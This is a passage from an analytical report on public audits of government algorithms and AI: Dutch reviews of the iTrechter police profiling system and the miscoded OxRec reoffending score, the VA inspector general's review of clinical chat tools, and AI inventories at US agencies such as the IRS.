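The organisations rated 30 systems as high risk under the European Union's AI Act, which sets strict requirements for them. About a third of these systems had no risk assessment. The Court warned that organisations had an incentive to choose a lower rating to avoid the requirements. A watchdog that used these ratings to decide what to audit could overlook the systems that most needed attention.

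The survey relied on self-reporting, a weakness it shares with the AI inventories that US agencies compile. The Court did not check whether the organisations' answers were correct or complete. It also left out military and national security systems and AI that civil servants used on their own initiative.

### A police algorithm on the motorways

Each May the Court publishes an audit of every ministry's annual report, and algorithms now come up in these routine audits. For example, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (2026) called for improvements to an algorithm that customs officers use in export checks. The audit of the justice ministry, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (2026), examined iTrechter, which the police use to search sensor data for signs of crime.

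The auditors looked at how a team that patrols the motorways and other main transport routes uses the system. A camera reads the number plate of every passing vehicle. The software compares the data with profiles of criminal behaviour and reports a "hit" if a vehicle fits one. Officers decide which hits to follow up, but they must also see other suspicious behaviour before they can use their powers.

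The Court checked 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them fully or partly. A public prosecutor must approve each profile before the police use it, and no profile may run for more than a year. The team often discusses its profiles with the people who build them, which helps it correct errors quickly.

However, the police had never done the data protection impact assessment required by law. The Court had found the same kind of omission in their crime prediction system four years earlier. The software was also out of date and could break down permanently. The police had been planning to replace it for five years, so this problem had existed for at least that long before the Court reported it.

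The police did not monitor what hits led to, so no one could establish how many hits officers had followed up or how many of those had produced a result. The police could therefore describe iTrechter as very valuable without having figures to test that claim. If the profiles are poor, officers may stop innocent drivers without good reason.

The justice minister replied on 29 April 2026, before publication. His letter dealt with national security strategy, delays in criminal cases and convictions recorded under the wrong name, and covered algorithms only in an annex. In its closing response, the Court pressed him on the delays and the wrong names but did not mention iTrechter. The Court also did not include the algorithm in the report's list of nine management shortcomings, which it tracks from year to year. The section on iTrechter made no formal recommendations, so there were none to follow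 up.

Parliament paid more attention, and its digital affairs committee sent the Court five questions about iTrechter. The answers, which appear in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), were more specific than the report. For about half of the profiles that the Court examined, the police had not explicitly justified why they needed the personal data. The police gave objective reasons for the characteristics in the profiles, which reduced the risk of direct discrimination. But they had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, which can occur when a profile describes innocent behaviour that is more common in one group.

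### What a check of controls can miss

The framework's main advantage is that auditors can ask different organisations the same questions and repeat them later. A summary by the EUROSAI IT Working Group, a network of European audit offices, describes the framework's purpose as assessing algorithms "in a consistent and uniform manner". The framework also reveals gaps that might seem accidental in a single case, such as the missing privacy assessments at the police. The comparison is only approximate, though, because the Court gave each algorithm an overall pass or fail in 2022 but gave iTrechter no overall result.

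The larger weakness is that many of the questions concern what an organisation has done to control its algorithm, so an auditor may not learn from the answers whether the outputs are right. The British benefits department would have satisfied an auditor who asked whether it tested its fraud model for bias, but its standard for a good result ignored the size of the gaps between groups. An organisation can also have secure software, clear responsibilities and complete documentation while its formula is wrong. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that Dutch justice inspectors found errors in the algorithms behind the probation service's reoffending score.

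The framework covers some causes of wrong outputs. The iTrechter audit, for example, checked whether the police update the algorithm when the rules change. Asking the same question in Australia could have exposed the fault in the job-seeker penalties, but only if the auditor had not simply accepted the department's answer.

In 2022, the Algemene Rekenkamer audited an algorithm that the Netherlands Enterprise Agency used to approve low-risk applications for COVID-19 support automatically and send the others to an official. The agency used its experience with earlier applications to improve new versions of the algorithm, but did not analyse the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received. The auditors concluded that, without this analysis, it was unclear whether the agency was right to approve or reject the applications, so someone still had to examine the decisions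 to find out.

Checking controls takes less work than recalculating outputs, so a small audit office can cover many more algorithms. It can then reserve recalculation for algorithms that have large effects on people and no good evidence that they work. Recalculating iTrechter's outputs could show whether the software had matched cars to the profiles correctly, but not whether the profiles helped to catch criminals, because the police did not keep track of what happened after a hit.

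## A faulty reoffending score at the Dutch probation service

In its first investigation of algorithms, the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security went beyond checking controls. It read the source code of OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, which the probation service uses to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend, and recalculated the tool's outputs. It found that the software had used the wrong formulas since the service introduced it in 2018. The inspectorate published its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), on 12 February 2026, more than seven years after the errors began.

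### How the score reaches a judge

Three organisations do probation work in the Netherlands. They supervise offenders and advise prosecutors and judges about suspects and convicted people, for example on whether treatment would make another offence less likely. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), an internal note by civil servants, acknowledges that this advice influences pre-trial detention and sentencing.

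A probation officer first gathers information about the person's life, such as their housing, addictions and criminal record. The officer then enters 13 characteristics into OxRec:

- sex, age, marital status and education
- employment, income and a score for the neighbourhood
- time in prison, a current violent offence and earlier violent convictions
- alcohol misuse, drug misuse and mental health problems

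OxRec gives each answer a weight. For the risk of a violent offence, for example, it subtracts 1.364 if the person is a woman and adds 0.4117 if the person misuses drugs. A formula turns the total into the probability of reoffending within one or two years. For offences of any kind, a probability under 30% counts as low risk, 30% to 50% as medium and over 50% as high. For violent offences, the boundaries are 10% and 30%.

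The software copies the result into the officer's report and immediately prompts the officer for a final judgement. Officers can depart from OxRec if they give reasons. In 2023 and 2024 the service used the tool about 43,500 times a year, and officers' judgements matched it in 78% of cases. Many officers might have reached the same judgement without it. But a training podcast told them that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin, and the inspectors, who interviewed five officers, heard that OxRec sometimes settled doubtful cases. The inspectors also found its estimates in 97 published court rulings, but Dutch courts publish only some of their rulings.

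### Three faults in the code

Between January and October 2025 the inspectors examined OxRec's code, design documents, version history, training material and usage figures. They also interviewed IT staff, directors and privacy officers. OxRec's developers had published its formulas and weights, so the inspectors could check the code against them. Outsiders could not check the British fraud model this way, because the department keeps its inputs secret.

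They found three faults, all present since 2018:

1. The software used the prisoners' formula for non-prisoners, and the non-prisoners' formula for prisoners.
2. It treated anyone who had spent less than six months in prison as a non-prisoner.
3. It used a weight of 0.512 for drug misuse, instead of 0.571, when estimating the risk of any new offence.

The first two faults cancelled each other out for people with short prison terms. The software wrongly classed them as non-prisoners but then applied the formula for prisoners, which was the correct one for them.

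Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, give the Dutch formulas. The probability of any new offence within two years is:

1 − S^exp(k × (T − 0.039))

T is the total of the person's weights. S is the share of people who would not reoffend if the part in the inner brackets were zero. For prisoners, S is 0.4450 and k is 0.8604. For non-prisoners, S is 0.5612 and k is 0.7741.

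In a simplified example, one person is leaving prison after a year, another has not been in prison, and both have a total of zero.

| | Correct formula | Swapped formula |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving prison after a year | 54%, high risk | 43%, medium risk |
| Not in prison | 43%, medium risk | 54%, high risk |

The wrong drug weight has a smaller effect. If the first person's total came entirely from drug misuse, the correct formula for prisoners would give 72% with the right weight and 70% with the wrong one.

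### Whether OxRec misjudged a quarter of cases

To measure the combined effect, the inspectors generated every possible combination of OxRec's inputs, more than 2.9 million. They calculated the probability for each combination twice, once with the published formulas and once the way the probation service's software did. The two probabilities always differed at least slightly, but often fell in the same risk category.

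| Risk category from the service's software | Any offence | Violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For offences of any kind, the software underestimated the probability of reoffending in 75% of the combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points. Where it overestimated, the average error was 6.2 points.

The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), reports a wrong assessment in "approximately a quarter of the recommendations". That overstates the result, which was 21% for any offence and 6% for violent offences. More importantly, these are shares of possible combinations of inputs, not of real recommendations, so a combination that describes hardly anyone counts as much as one that describes thousands of people.

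This could change which kind of error was more common. Three of OxRec's four categories for time in prison cover terms of six months or more, so people with such terms probably make up most of the simulated cases. The swap made their scores too low. But among the 15,401 people in the study by Fazel and colleagues, only about 1,960 had spent six months or more in prison, while 6,329 were non-prisoners, whose scores the swap made too high. If the service's caseload was similar, the swap raised about three people's scores for every one that it lowered. Some of the other faults lowered scores, so it is unknown whether the faults together raised more scores than they lowered.

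The inspectors did not recalculate a sample of real cases, which could have settled the matter. They also did not investigate how the wrong scores affected officers' advice or judges' decisions.

The 21% includes the effect of two characteristics that the Dutch version leaves out. One is severe mental illness, such as psychosis, for which the developers had no Dutch data. The software scores everyone as if they had no such illness, so it underestimates the risk for those who do. The other is migration background, which the service removed because using it would have been direct discrimination.

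### Neighbourhood and income

Removing migration background did not end the concern about discrimination. In 2020 Gijs van Dijck, a law professor, argued that the neighbourhood score could stand in for ethnicity, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain areas. The probation service replied that OxRec had no question about ethnicity, and the minister responsible replied that the neighbourhood score reflected socio-economic status. Neither explained why the neighbourhood score could not also reflect ethnicity.

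The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers both neighbourhood and income likely substitutes for race or nationality. Under its standards, an organisation may use them only if, among other conditions, they substantially improve the predictions and there is no reasonable alternative. The inspectors found that the service had never compared OxRec's accuracy with and without these two inputs. The service had written that the neighbourhood score changed the probabilities by only 0 to 2% on average; the effect of income is unknown. The small effect of the neighbourhood score weakens the case for keeping it, but also suggests that any discrimination through it would usually be small.

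The inspectors did not test whether OxRec gave people with a migration background worse results. In written answers to parliament (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)*), the government agreed that both inputs are linked to reoffending and that ignoring such factors could make estimates less realistic. It said the service would remove them only if they led to unjustified distinctions between people.

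The service removed migration background from OxRec by giving everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because that was the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners in the original data. The weight is negative, so as a side effect, people with a migration background now receive slightly higher scores than they would if OxRec still used that information.

### Why nobody noticed

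The probation service chose OxRec partly because scientists had validated it. Researchers at Oxford University had built the tool from data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners held between 2001 and 2009. Before the Dutch launch, the service asked them to test it on people whom Dutch probation officers had assessed in 2011 and 2012. The original version predicted far too much reoffending, so the researchers adjusted the formulas to match Dutch rates but kept the weights derived from the Swedish data.

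Even the adjusted model was only moderately good at telling who would reoffend. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.68 for violent offences, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. The Dutch defined 11 of the 13 characteristics differently, for example by counting volunteering and looking after children as having a job. These differences may have made the predictions less accurate, and correcting the code would not fix them.

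The validation tested the formulas on a research dataset, not in the software that probation officers later used, so it could not reveal that the service had put the formulas in the wrong places. Later research had the same limitation. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested OxRec on 1,770 people and found that it predicted violent reoffending reasonably well, while the Dutch service was still running a faulty version. Van Dijck had criticised the choice of inputs, and answering that criticism would not necessarily have led anyone to check the code.

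Nobody at the service had overall responsibility for maintaining OxRec. Knowledge about algorithms was spread across the three organisations, whose directors decided on changes after occasional advice. The service had too few software tests to catch the errors. A simple test would have compared a few results worked out by hand from the published formulas with those on the screen.

Officers could not easily have noticed the fault, because the software did not show them the weights and they often never learned whether the people they had assessed reoffended. Even a sound score can seem wrong in an individual case, since a person with a 43% risk may or may not commit another crime.

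Comparing predictions with outcomes across thousands of cases could have exposed the problem. Fazel and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a study of new cases was under way in the Netherlands, but the inspectors found that the service did not regularly revalidate OxRec and had no plans to do so. The justice ministry's research centre already measures reoffending every two years, including among people who have left prison or finished probation supervision, according to a government letter on 1848.nl, *Tweejaarlijkse Recidivemonitor* (2026). In the 2019 study, 44% of prisoners and 28% of non-prisoners reoffended within two years. If the service had checked the two groups separately, it would probably have seen that non-prisoners' scores were too high.

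### The correction and the pause

The inspectorate warned the service's directors in July 2025, seven months before it published the report. The service corrected the swap that autumn but kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day of publication. The government explained that the service had needed time to make new working arrangements for its staff (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)*). This is a reasonable argument for planning a pause, but officers meanwhile continued to use a tool their directors knew was unreliable. The inspectorate had wanted the service to fix all the software faults as soon as possible, or suspend OxRec if it could not fix them quickly.

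During the pause, officers still assess the risk of reoffending, but colleagues check their assessments instead of OxRec being used. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the service accepted all five of the inspectorate's recommendations. It commissioned the privacy assessment that the law had already required, and promised to verify the whole software implementation before using OxRec again. The service intends to bring the tool back because it believes OxRec makes advice more consistent. The government promised parliament an update in autumn 2026.

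Jessica Westerik, the director of the largest probation organisation, could not rule out that the errors had led to early releases or longer sentences, but thought this very unlikely, DutchNews.nl reported. The government knew of no one who had wrongly received a heavier sentence, but argued that nobody can now reconstruct what an officer would have advised with a correct score. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that the errors did no harm.

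The probation service could still recalculate the scores if it has kept the inputs, although the government is right that it cannot rerun human judgements. The service could then find the people whose risk category was wrong and tell them or their lawyers. The inspectors thought the service could have used data collected since 2018 to retrain the model, which suggests that it still has at least some of the inputs.

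### Whether OxRec counts as AI

The inspectorate and the probation service also disagreed about whether the EU's AI Act covers OxRec. The service argued that OxRec is not AI because it does not keep learning while in use. The inspectorate answered that the Act's definition does not require this, and that OxRec had learned its weights from data about Swedish prisoners. It concluded that OxRec is a high-risk system under the Act and would have to meet most of the Act's requirements from August 2030.

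Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, agree that a system can be AI without continuing to learn, but are less certain that OxRec qualifies. Its method, Cox regression, dates from the 1970s. Researchers choose the characteristics and how to combine them, and the computer estimates only the weights. A neural network can pick out a separate risk group, such as young people with many convictions, without researchers specifying it. However, computer scientists routinely describe some equally simple methods, such as those in spam filters, as machine learning, so simplicity alone doesn't rule OxRec out.

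A broad definition of AI could extend the Act to everyday statistics in medicine, education and banking. A narrow one could exclude scores that affect whether someone goes to prison, even though the Act lists the prediction of reoffending as high-risk. Bijlsma and colleagues also question why the inspectorate classified OxRec as AI but not three other tools that the service uses for male sex offenders. The inspectorate reasoned that people had devised those tools' scoring rules, but the rules also came from statistical research. The European Commission's guidance favours a broad reading but is not binding, so the final decision rests with the EU's Court of Justice. Until it rules, regulators in the 27 member states may classify the same kind of tool differently.

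## Chat tools in United States veterans' hospitals

The Dutch inspectors could recalculate OxRec's scores because its developers had published fixed formulas. A chat tool has no such formula and writes new text for every request, and the same software can draft both emails and medical records. When the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) examined two chat tools in the department's hospitals, the main question was whether anyone would notice if the tools made mistakes.

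The VA gives its staff two chat tools, VA GPT, which it built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Both are general-purpose tools, but the VA allows staff to enter patients' health information into them. A doctor can paste in the transcript of a consultation with a prompt such as "write a visit note" and copy the answer into the patient's record.

VA GPT had over 95,000 users by early 2026, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. In its AI strategy, the VA (2025) estimated that the tool saved each user about 10 hours a month and cost $1.25 per user.

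### An early warning after three months

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 October 2025 | The inspector general's office opens the review |
| 20 October to 12 November 2025 | A government shutdown stops the work |
| 5 January 2026 | The office sends a draft warning to the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs the hospitals |
| 15 January 2026 | The office publishes the warning |
| 5 February 2026 | The inspectors finish analysing their evidence |
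| 19 May 2026 | The VHA replies to the draft report |
| 11 June 2026 | The office publishes the final report |

In a short memorandum, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the VA's Office of Inspector General warned leaders of the Veterans Health Administration (VHA) that they had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The officials who introduced the chat tools had not coordinated with the National Center for Patient Safety, the VHA's unit for preventing medical errors. The memorandum made no recommendations.

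Publishing a warning before the final report suits a system that changes quickly, because a warning needs only one well-supported fact. After about ten weeks of actual work, the inspectors knew that nobody was tracking errors, and by publishing in January they told the VHA five months sooner than the final report would have. Recommendations take longer because each must name something that the agency can do and that inspectors can later verify, which requires inspectors to understand the causes of a problem and hear the agency's objections. The final report appeared four months after the inspectors had finished their analysis. Neither tool could search the web when the inspectors examined them, but the VHA had enabled web search in Copilot Chat by the time that report came out.

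However, an agency can ignore a warning without rejecting any recommendation, as Chicago's police could with the ShotSpotter report. The VA office avoided this problem by promising to assess the department's response in its final report, so officials had a reason to act before then.

The VA's AI leaders responded mostly with committee changes and plans. They gave the National Center for Patient Safety a place on the subcommittee that assesses AI. In 2025 the center had asked for an AI category in the system for reporting medical errors, but had received no formal decision. The VA took up the request again after the warning. The center also planned to teach staff to recognise and report incidents involving AI.

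None of these steps changed what clinicians could do with the chat tools. In Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*, a VA official responded to the warning by saying that clinicians used AI only as a support tool and that staff always made the decisions about care.

### What the inspectors examined

For their final report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), VA OIG inspectors interviewed leaders in the VHA and the VA's technology office and read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes. In describing their methods, they do not mention interviewing doctors or nurses who used the tools.

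The VA could not tell the inspectors how many clinicians used the tools for patient care, because it had no way to measure this. As a rough guide to interest, the inspectors looked at two online discussion sites about AI for VA staff. Over 90 days, one had 10,997 active users and the other had 4,835. According to the Bureaucracy Times blog post *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026), some news outlets reported that more than 15,000 staff were using the chatbots, apparently by adding these figures together. But the figures count visitors to the discussion sites, and the same person may have visited both.

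The best evidence of clinical use came from an app that two VHA employees had built for sharing prompts. It contained 135 prompts, and the inspectors classified 79 of them as clinical:

- 56 for writing clinical notes
- 17 for summarising a patient's care
- 6 for other clinical purposes

These prompts show that staff were preparing instructions for medical records and sharing them with colleagues. They are not enough to estimate what proportion of all use was clinical, because uploading a prompt was voluntary and the inspectors did not report how often each prompt was used.

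The office did not measure the error rate of either tool but cited a study of AI-written clinical notes by Elham Asgari and colleagues. About 1.5% of the sentences contained a hallucination, meaning false or invented information. Of the hallucinations, 44% were major, meaning they could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The AI also left out 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were major.

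If 1.5% of sentences contain a hallucination and 44% of those hallucinations are major, about 0.66% of sentences contain a major hallucination. That is about one for every five 30-sentence notes. The VA's rate may differ, because error rates depend on the model and the prompt. It could be higher, because nobody at the VA centrally checked the prompts that staff were sharing.

The inspectors could have tested this themselves, for example by running the 56 note-writing prompts on transcripts of simulated consultations and asking doctors to count the errors. The result would have gone out of date when the VA or Microsoft updated a tool, but the inspectors could have kept the transcripts and repeated the test. Without such a test, they established that the VA was not controlling a risk but did not establish how large the risk was.

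### The federal rule for high-impact AI

The inspectors judged the VA against a 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), directs agencies to adopt AI faster and remove needless bureaucracy, and sets minimum safeguards for high-impact AI. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum. Friedler and Selbst (2026) trace both documents to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*.

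AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, including their health. The memorandum presumes that this applies to AI used as such a basis for diagnosing patients, assessing their risks or treating them. AI can be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision. An agency that uses high-impact AI must:

1. test it before deployment
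2. assess its likely effects in writing, and have someone who did not develop it review the assessment
3. monitor its performance and any harm while it is in use
4. train the people who operate it
5. provide suitable human oversight
6. give people affected by its decisions a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
7. take account of feedback from users and the public

The third requirement is that federal agencies monitor AI continuously. They must carry out tests and periodic human reviews where feasible. Their monitoring must be able to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the AI after deployment and changes in how people use it. Agencies must also document the AI's use and, where possible, develop ways to trace it.

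Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they had put these safeguards in place. If a high-impact use does not meet the requirements, the agency must safely stop using the AI for that purpose. Small, temporary pilots are exempt under certain conditions, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements. But agencies decide for themselves which uses are high-impact, which gives them an incentive to choose a lower rating, the same incentive the Netherlands Court of Audit warned about. Audits of other US agencies have found similar gaps in classification.

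### Search engines and scribes

Nextgov/FCW reports that the VA labelled 215 of the 367 AI uses in its 2025 inventory as high-impact. The VA did not apply that label to VA GPT or Copilot Chat. Its AI leaders told the inspectors that using these tools was like using a search engine, and they emphasised each user's responsibility.

The inspectors called the analogy flawed because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text. The difference matters to a busy doctor because a search result leads to a page the doctor can read and judge, but an invented sentence in a draft note looks the same as one taken from the transcript.

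The VA treated another tool, the Ambient AI Scribe, very differently. The scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note. About 4,000 VA staff were using it in a pilot, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Expands AI Footprint With 367 Use Cases Across Enterprise*.

| | VA GPT and Copilot Chat | Ambient AI Scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Clinical information and a prompt from the user | The conversation between clinician and patient |
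| Typical clinical output | A draft note or summary | A draft note |
| VA's classification | Not high-impact | High-impact |
| Safeguards | General training and tips; responsibility rests with the user | The minimum federal safeguards, including testing and monitoring |

A doctor could therefore paste a transcript into VA GPT and get much the same kind of note as the scribe produces, without the same safeguards.

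The VA at least partly intended the chat tools for clinical use, although it could argue that they had different purposes. One of its AI leaders told the inspectors that the tools were "not purpose-built as clinical solutions", and the OMB memorandum's introduction says safeguards should be proportionate to the risk from an AI's "intended use". But the VA had approved both tools for use with patient information. It also ran training on generative AI in health care and shared instructions for writing clinical notes with VA GPT.

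If a doctor reads and corrects a draft note first, it is harder to say whether the draft is "a principal basis" for a medical decision. If it is not, the scribe may not be high-impact either. But the VA had already decided that the scribe was high-impact, and other clinicians may later rely on a note without knowing how carefully its author checked the draft, so the inspectors were right to question why the VA treated the chat tools differently.

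The rule makes this kind of mistake hard to correct because agencies have to monitor changes in use only for AI they have labelled high-impact. If an agency classifies a chat tool as an office assistant, it has no duty under that requirement to find out whether doctors have started using it for medical records.

VA leaders said they had put quick access to the chat tools ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. One said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". This fits the OMB memorandum's call for less bureaucracy, but the inspectors pointed out that the memorandum also requires safeguards in proportion to the risk.

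Safeguards did not stop the scribe from spreading. After successful pilots, the VA planned to expand it gradually (Robles, 2026, *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots*). A large contract for this kind of software followed (Pennic, 2026, *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract*). The safeguards may still have slowed its spread, since far more people were using VA GPT during the pilot. But VA GPT may also have had more users because it was very cheap and useful for many other tasks.

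### Why errors leave no trace

VHA staff report medical errors and near misses in the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which the VHA shares with the Defense Health Agency, its military counterpart. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for mentions of AI and found none.

A hypothetical case shows why this is not reassuring. A doctor asks VA GPT to turn a transcript into a visit note, and the tool leaves out the patient's allergy to penicillin. The doctor misses the omission and copies the note into the record. Six months later, a second doctor relies on the note and prescribes penicillin, and the patient has a severe reaction. A nurse reports a medication error. The investigator sees the first doctor's name on the note and concludes that that doctor forgot to record the allergy.

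The reporting system had no AI category for the nurse to choose, and the note had no label showing the investigator that AI had written it, though nobody had hidden anything. The National Center for Patient Safety's AI lead acknowledged the problem to the inspectors and said, "We don't have the best answer yet."

The VA needs both a label on AI-written notes and an AI category in incident reports. Suppose that in one year AI drafts 1 million notes, which lead to 50 reported incidents, while clinicians write 4 million notes themselves, which lead to 100. That is 5 incidents per 100,000 AI-drafted notes and 2.5 per 100,000 others, a difference worth investigating. The VA could not calculate these rates without the labels, because it would not know how many notes AI had drafted. If it had the labels but no AI category, someone would have to look up the notes behind each incident to find out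 whether AI was involved.

Recording the prompt and the version of the tool would also help. A prompt that regularly produces notes with allergies missing could spread to hundreds of clinicians through the sharing app, and investigators would need to know which notes were written with it.

An agency therefore needs to be able to trace AI output in order to monitor it, and it can't easily add this ability afterwards. The VA has no way to identify the AI-written notes already in its records, so even an inspector general with full access to them could not count the errors. Labelling new notes is also difficult, because a clinician may rewrite most of a draft or copy only two sentences from it, and when clinicians copy and paste text, the label may depend on their remembering to add it.

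### Three recommendations due in April 2027

The inspectors addressed all three recommendations to the Under Secretary for Health, who heads the VHA. The VHA set April 2027 as the target date for each.

| Recommendation | Reply | What the VHA plans |
|---|---|---|
| Review the current use of chat tools, and define permitted clinical uses, oversight responsibilities and ways to reduce risk | Agreed in principle | Guidance on testing, monitoring, training and penalties for inappropriate use |
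| Evaluate whether to adapt the safeguards for tools such as the scribe to chat tools in clinical use | Agreed | Guidance on quality checks before and during clinical use |
| Build AI risks into existing patient safety programmes and train staff to report incidents | Agreed | Educational material and an updated reporting system |

The recommendations do not go as far as the findings. None explicitly requires the VA to label AI-written notes, though the VHA's plans include unspecified "transparency mechanisms" that could include labels. The second calls only for an evaluation, and the VHA did not commit in its reply to classifying the chat tools as high-impact. If they were classified that way, the VA would immediately have to meet the minimum safeguards, obtain a waiver or stop the clinical use, because the OMB deadline has passed.

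The planned penalties could also undermine the third recommendation. Clinicians who may be punished for misusing a chat tool have a reason not to mention it in an incident report. The Joint Commission, which accredits VHA hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommend voluntary, blinded reporting of AI-related incidents in guidance that the inspectors' report cites.

In July 2026 the tracking page for VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* showed all three recommendations as open. Their target date is ten months after the report, which is a long time for software that gained web search during the review. Clinicians can keep using the tools in the meantime.

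John Bartrum, the Under Secretary for Health who made the commitments, signed the replies in May and left his post on 6 July (Kime, 2026, *VA’s top health administrator departs post, temporary replacement named*). The VA's chief technology and AI officer had announced his departure in March, according to Bureaucracy Times. The VHA is also reorganising. In December, Kime (2026) reported in *VA healthcare reorganization complete, being ‘fine-tuned,’ Secretary Collins says* that the framework was in place and that the VHA was starting to implement it. The recommendations apply to whoever holds the office, but Bartrum's successors may have less interest in a plan they did not write.

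### Inspectors who use Copilot Chat

The inspectors disclose in an appendix to the final report that they used Copilot Chat, one of the tools they were examining, to review interview transcripts, documents and other evidence. They used standard prompts that colleagues had evaluated, compared the output with the original material and took full responsibility for the report. This was more careful than the VA's approach of letting staff share prompts that nobody had checked.

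Graham reported in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (September 2026) that the VA Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) also used Copilot Chat in its audits of health care facilities. VA OIG's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategies* (2025) describes other AI tools that transcribe and summarise interviews.

The office's safeguard, comparing an AI summary with a transcript, is a good way to catch invented statements because the inspector can look for each one in the original. It is less reliable for omissions, since an inspector who starts from the summary has no cue to look for what is missing. In the study that the office cited, omissions were more than twice as common as hallucinations. If Copilot Chat leaves a nurse's complaint out of the summary of a long interview, the inspectors may never follow it up.

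The office classified its own use as not high-impact because its inspectors do not use AI as the principal basis for decisions. VA officials had defended the chat tools similarly, saying that clinicians used AI only for support. The inspectors have a better case, since a summary of an interview is further from a patient's treatment than a clinical note. But the office also decides this for itself. According to VA OIG's *Compliance Plan for the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), an internal subcommittee assesses each proposed use.

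The more an inspector general's office relies on a tool, the more awkward it becomes to report that the tool is unreliable, because readers could then doubt the office's own earlier reports. Using the tool does not make the office dependent on the VA in the way that a budget cut or a dismissal could, and in this case the office, whose head President Trump had replaced in 2025, still criticised the department's safeguards and its leaders' reasoning. If the inspectors use the department's installation of Copilot Chat, however, the department's technology staff might be able to see their prompts or change the settings. The report does not explain how the office separates its use from the department's.

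Using chat tools regularly probably makes inspectors better at asking about prompts and errors, but it does not teach them how to measure an error rate. The inspection team's four members listed qualifications in psychology, social work, law and medicine, which prepared them well to understand clinical notes. The office also employs people who develop algorithms and models, and a future review could bring the two groups together to test the chat tools' output. They could start with the office's own use of Copilot Chat, by having some inspectors read a sample of transcripts without AI and counting what the tool had left out.

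## Audits of whole AI portfolios at United States agencies

The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs took eight months to examine two chat tools, and the department's inventory lists 367 AI uses. No inspector general has the staff to look that closely at every entry. Some US watchdogs therefore carry out portfolio audits, which check whether an agency has basic controls over all its listed AI uses, such as risk assessments, test records and a person in charge.

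Federal agencies call this list an AI use case inventory. A use case is one application of AI for a particular purpose, so a single product can have several entries. A 2020 executive order directed agencies to compile inventories, and the Advancing American AI Act now requires them. American auditors usually start from the agency's existing inventory, whereas the Dutch audit office compiled its own list by questioning organisations.

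The Government Accountability Office, or GAO, audits the federal government for Congress. In December 2023 it reported that 20 of 23 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned AI uses, and it made 35 recommendations.

### How many AI projects the tax agency had

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has its own watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). When TIGTA's staff began reviewing the agency's AI in 2023, they could not determine how much there was. TIGTA's *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated To Ensure the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024) gives the totals they found.

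| Date of list | AI projects at the IRS |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 22 |
| August 2022 | 10 |
| June 2023 | 9 |
| July 2023 | 33 |
| December 2023 | 68 |

Officials found the 33 projects by filtering a spreadsheet of 356 data projects on a field that each project's owner had filled in. TIGTA's staff removed seven misclassified projects and added two that the IRS had missed, which left 28. The owners then told them that another seven did not use AI. At most 14 of the 33 projects were therefore mislabelled, but TIGTA gives the number as 16 elsewhere in its report. TIGTA said the lists were inconsistent because the technology was new and federal guidance was limited.

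The IRS's network logs provided firmer evidence because they did not depend on anyone filling in a form. Between 31 October 2023 and 29 January 2024, employees tried 531 times to open ChatGPT, which the IRS prohibits. They also reached another AI website 191 times, because the security team had identified it but not written a rule to block it. An inventory of official projects would not show this kind of use.

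TIGTA recommended that the IRS keep checking its logs and speed up its new AI governance arrangements. The IRS agreed. A year later, the federal website for inspectors general still listed both recommendations as open.

### The September 2026 audit of the IRS

The IRS had 126 AI uses in its inventory by June 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March report on the agency. Of these, 65 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research, so the public could see at most 61. Unlike outside researchers, auditors can examine the rest. GAO also found that the inventory left out some of the IRS's AI uses.

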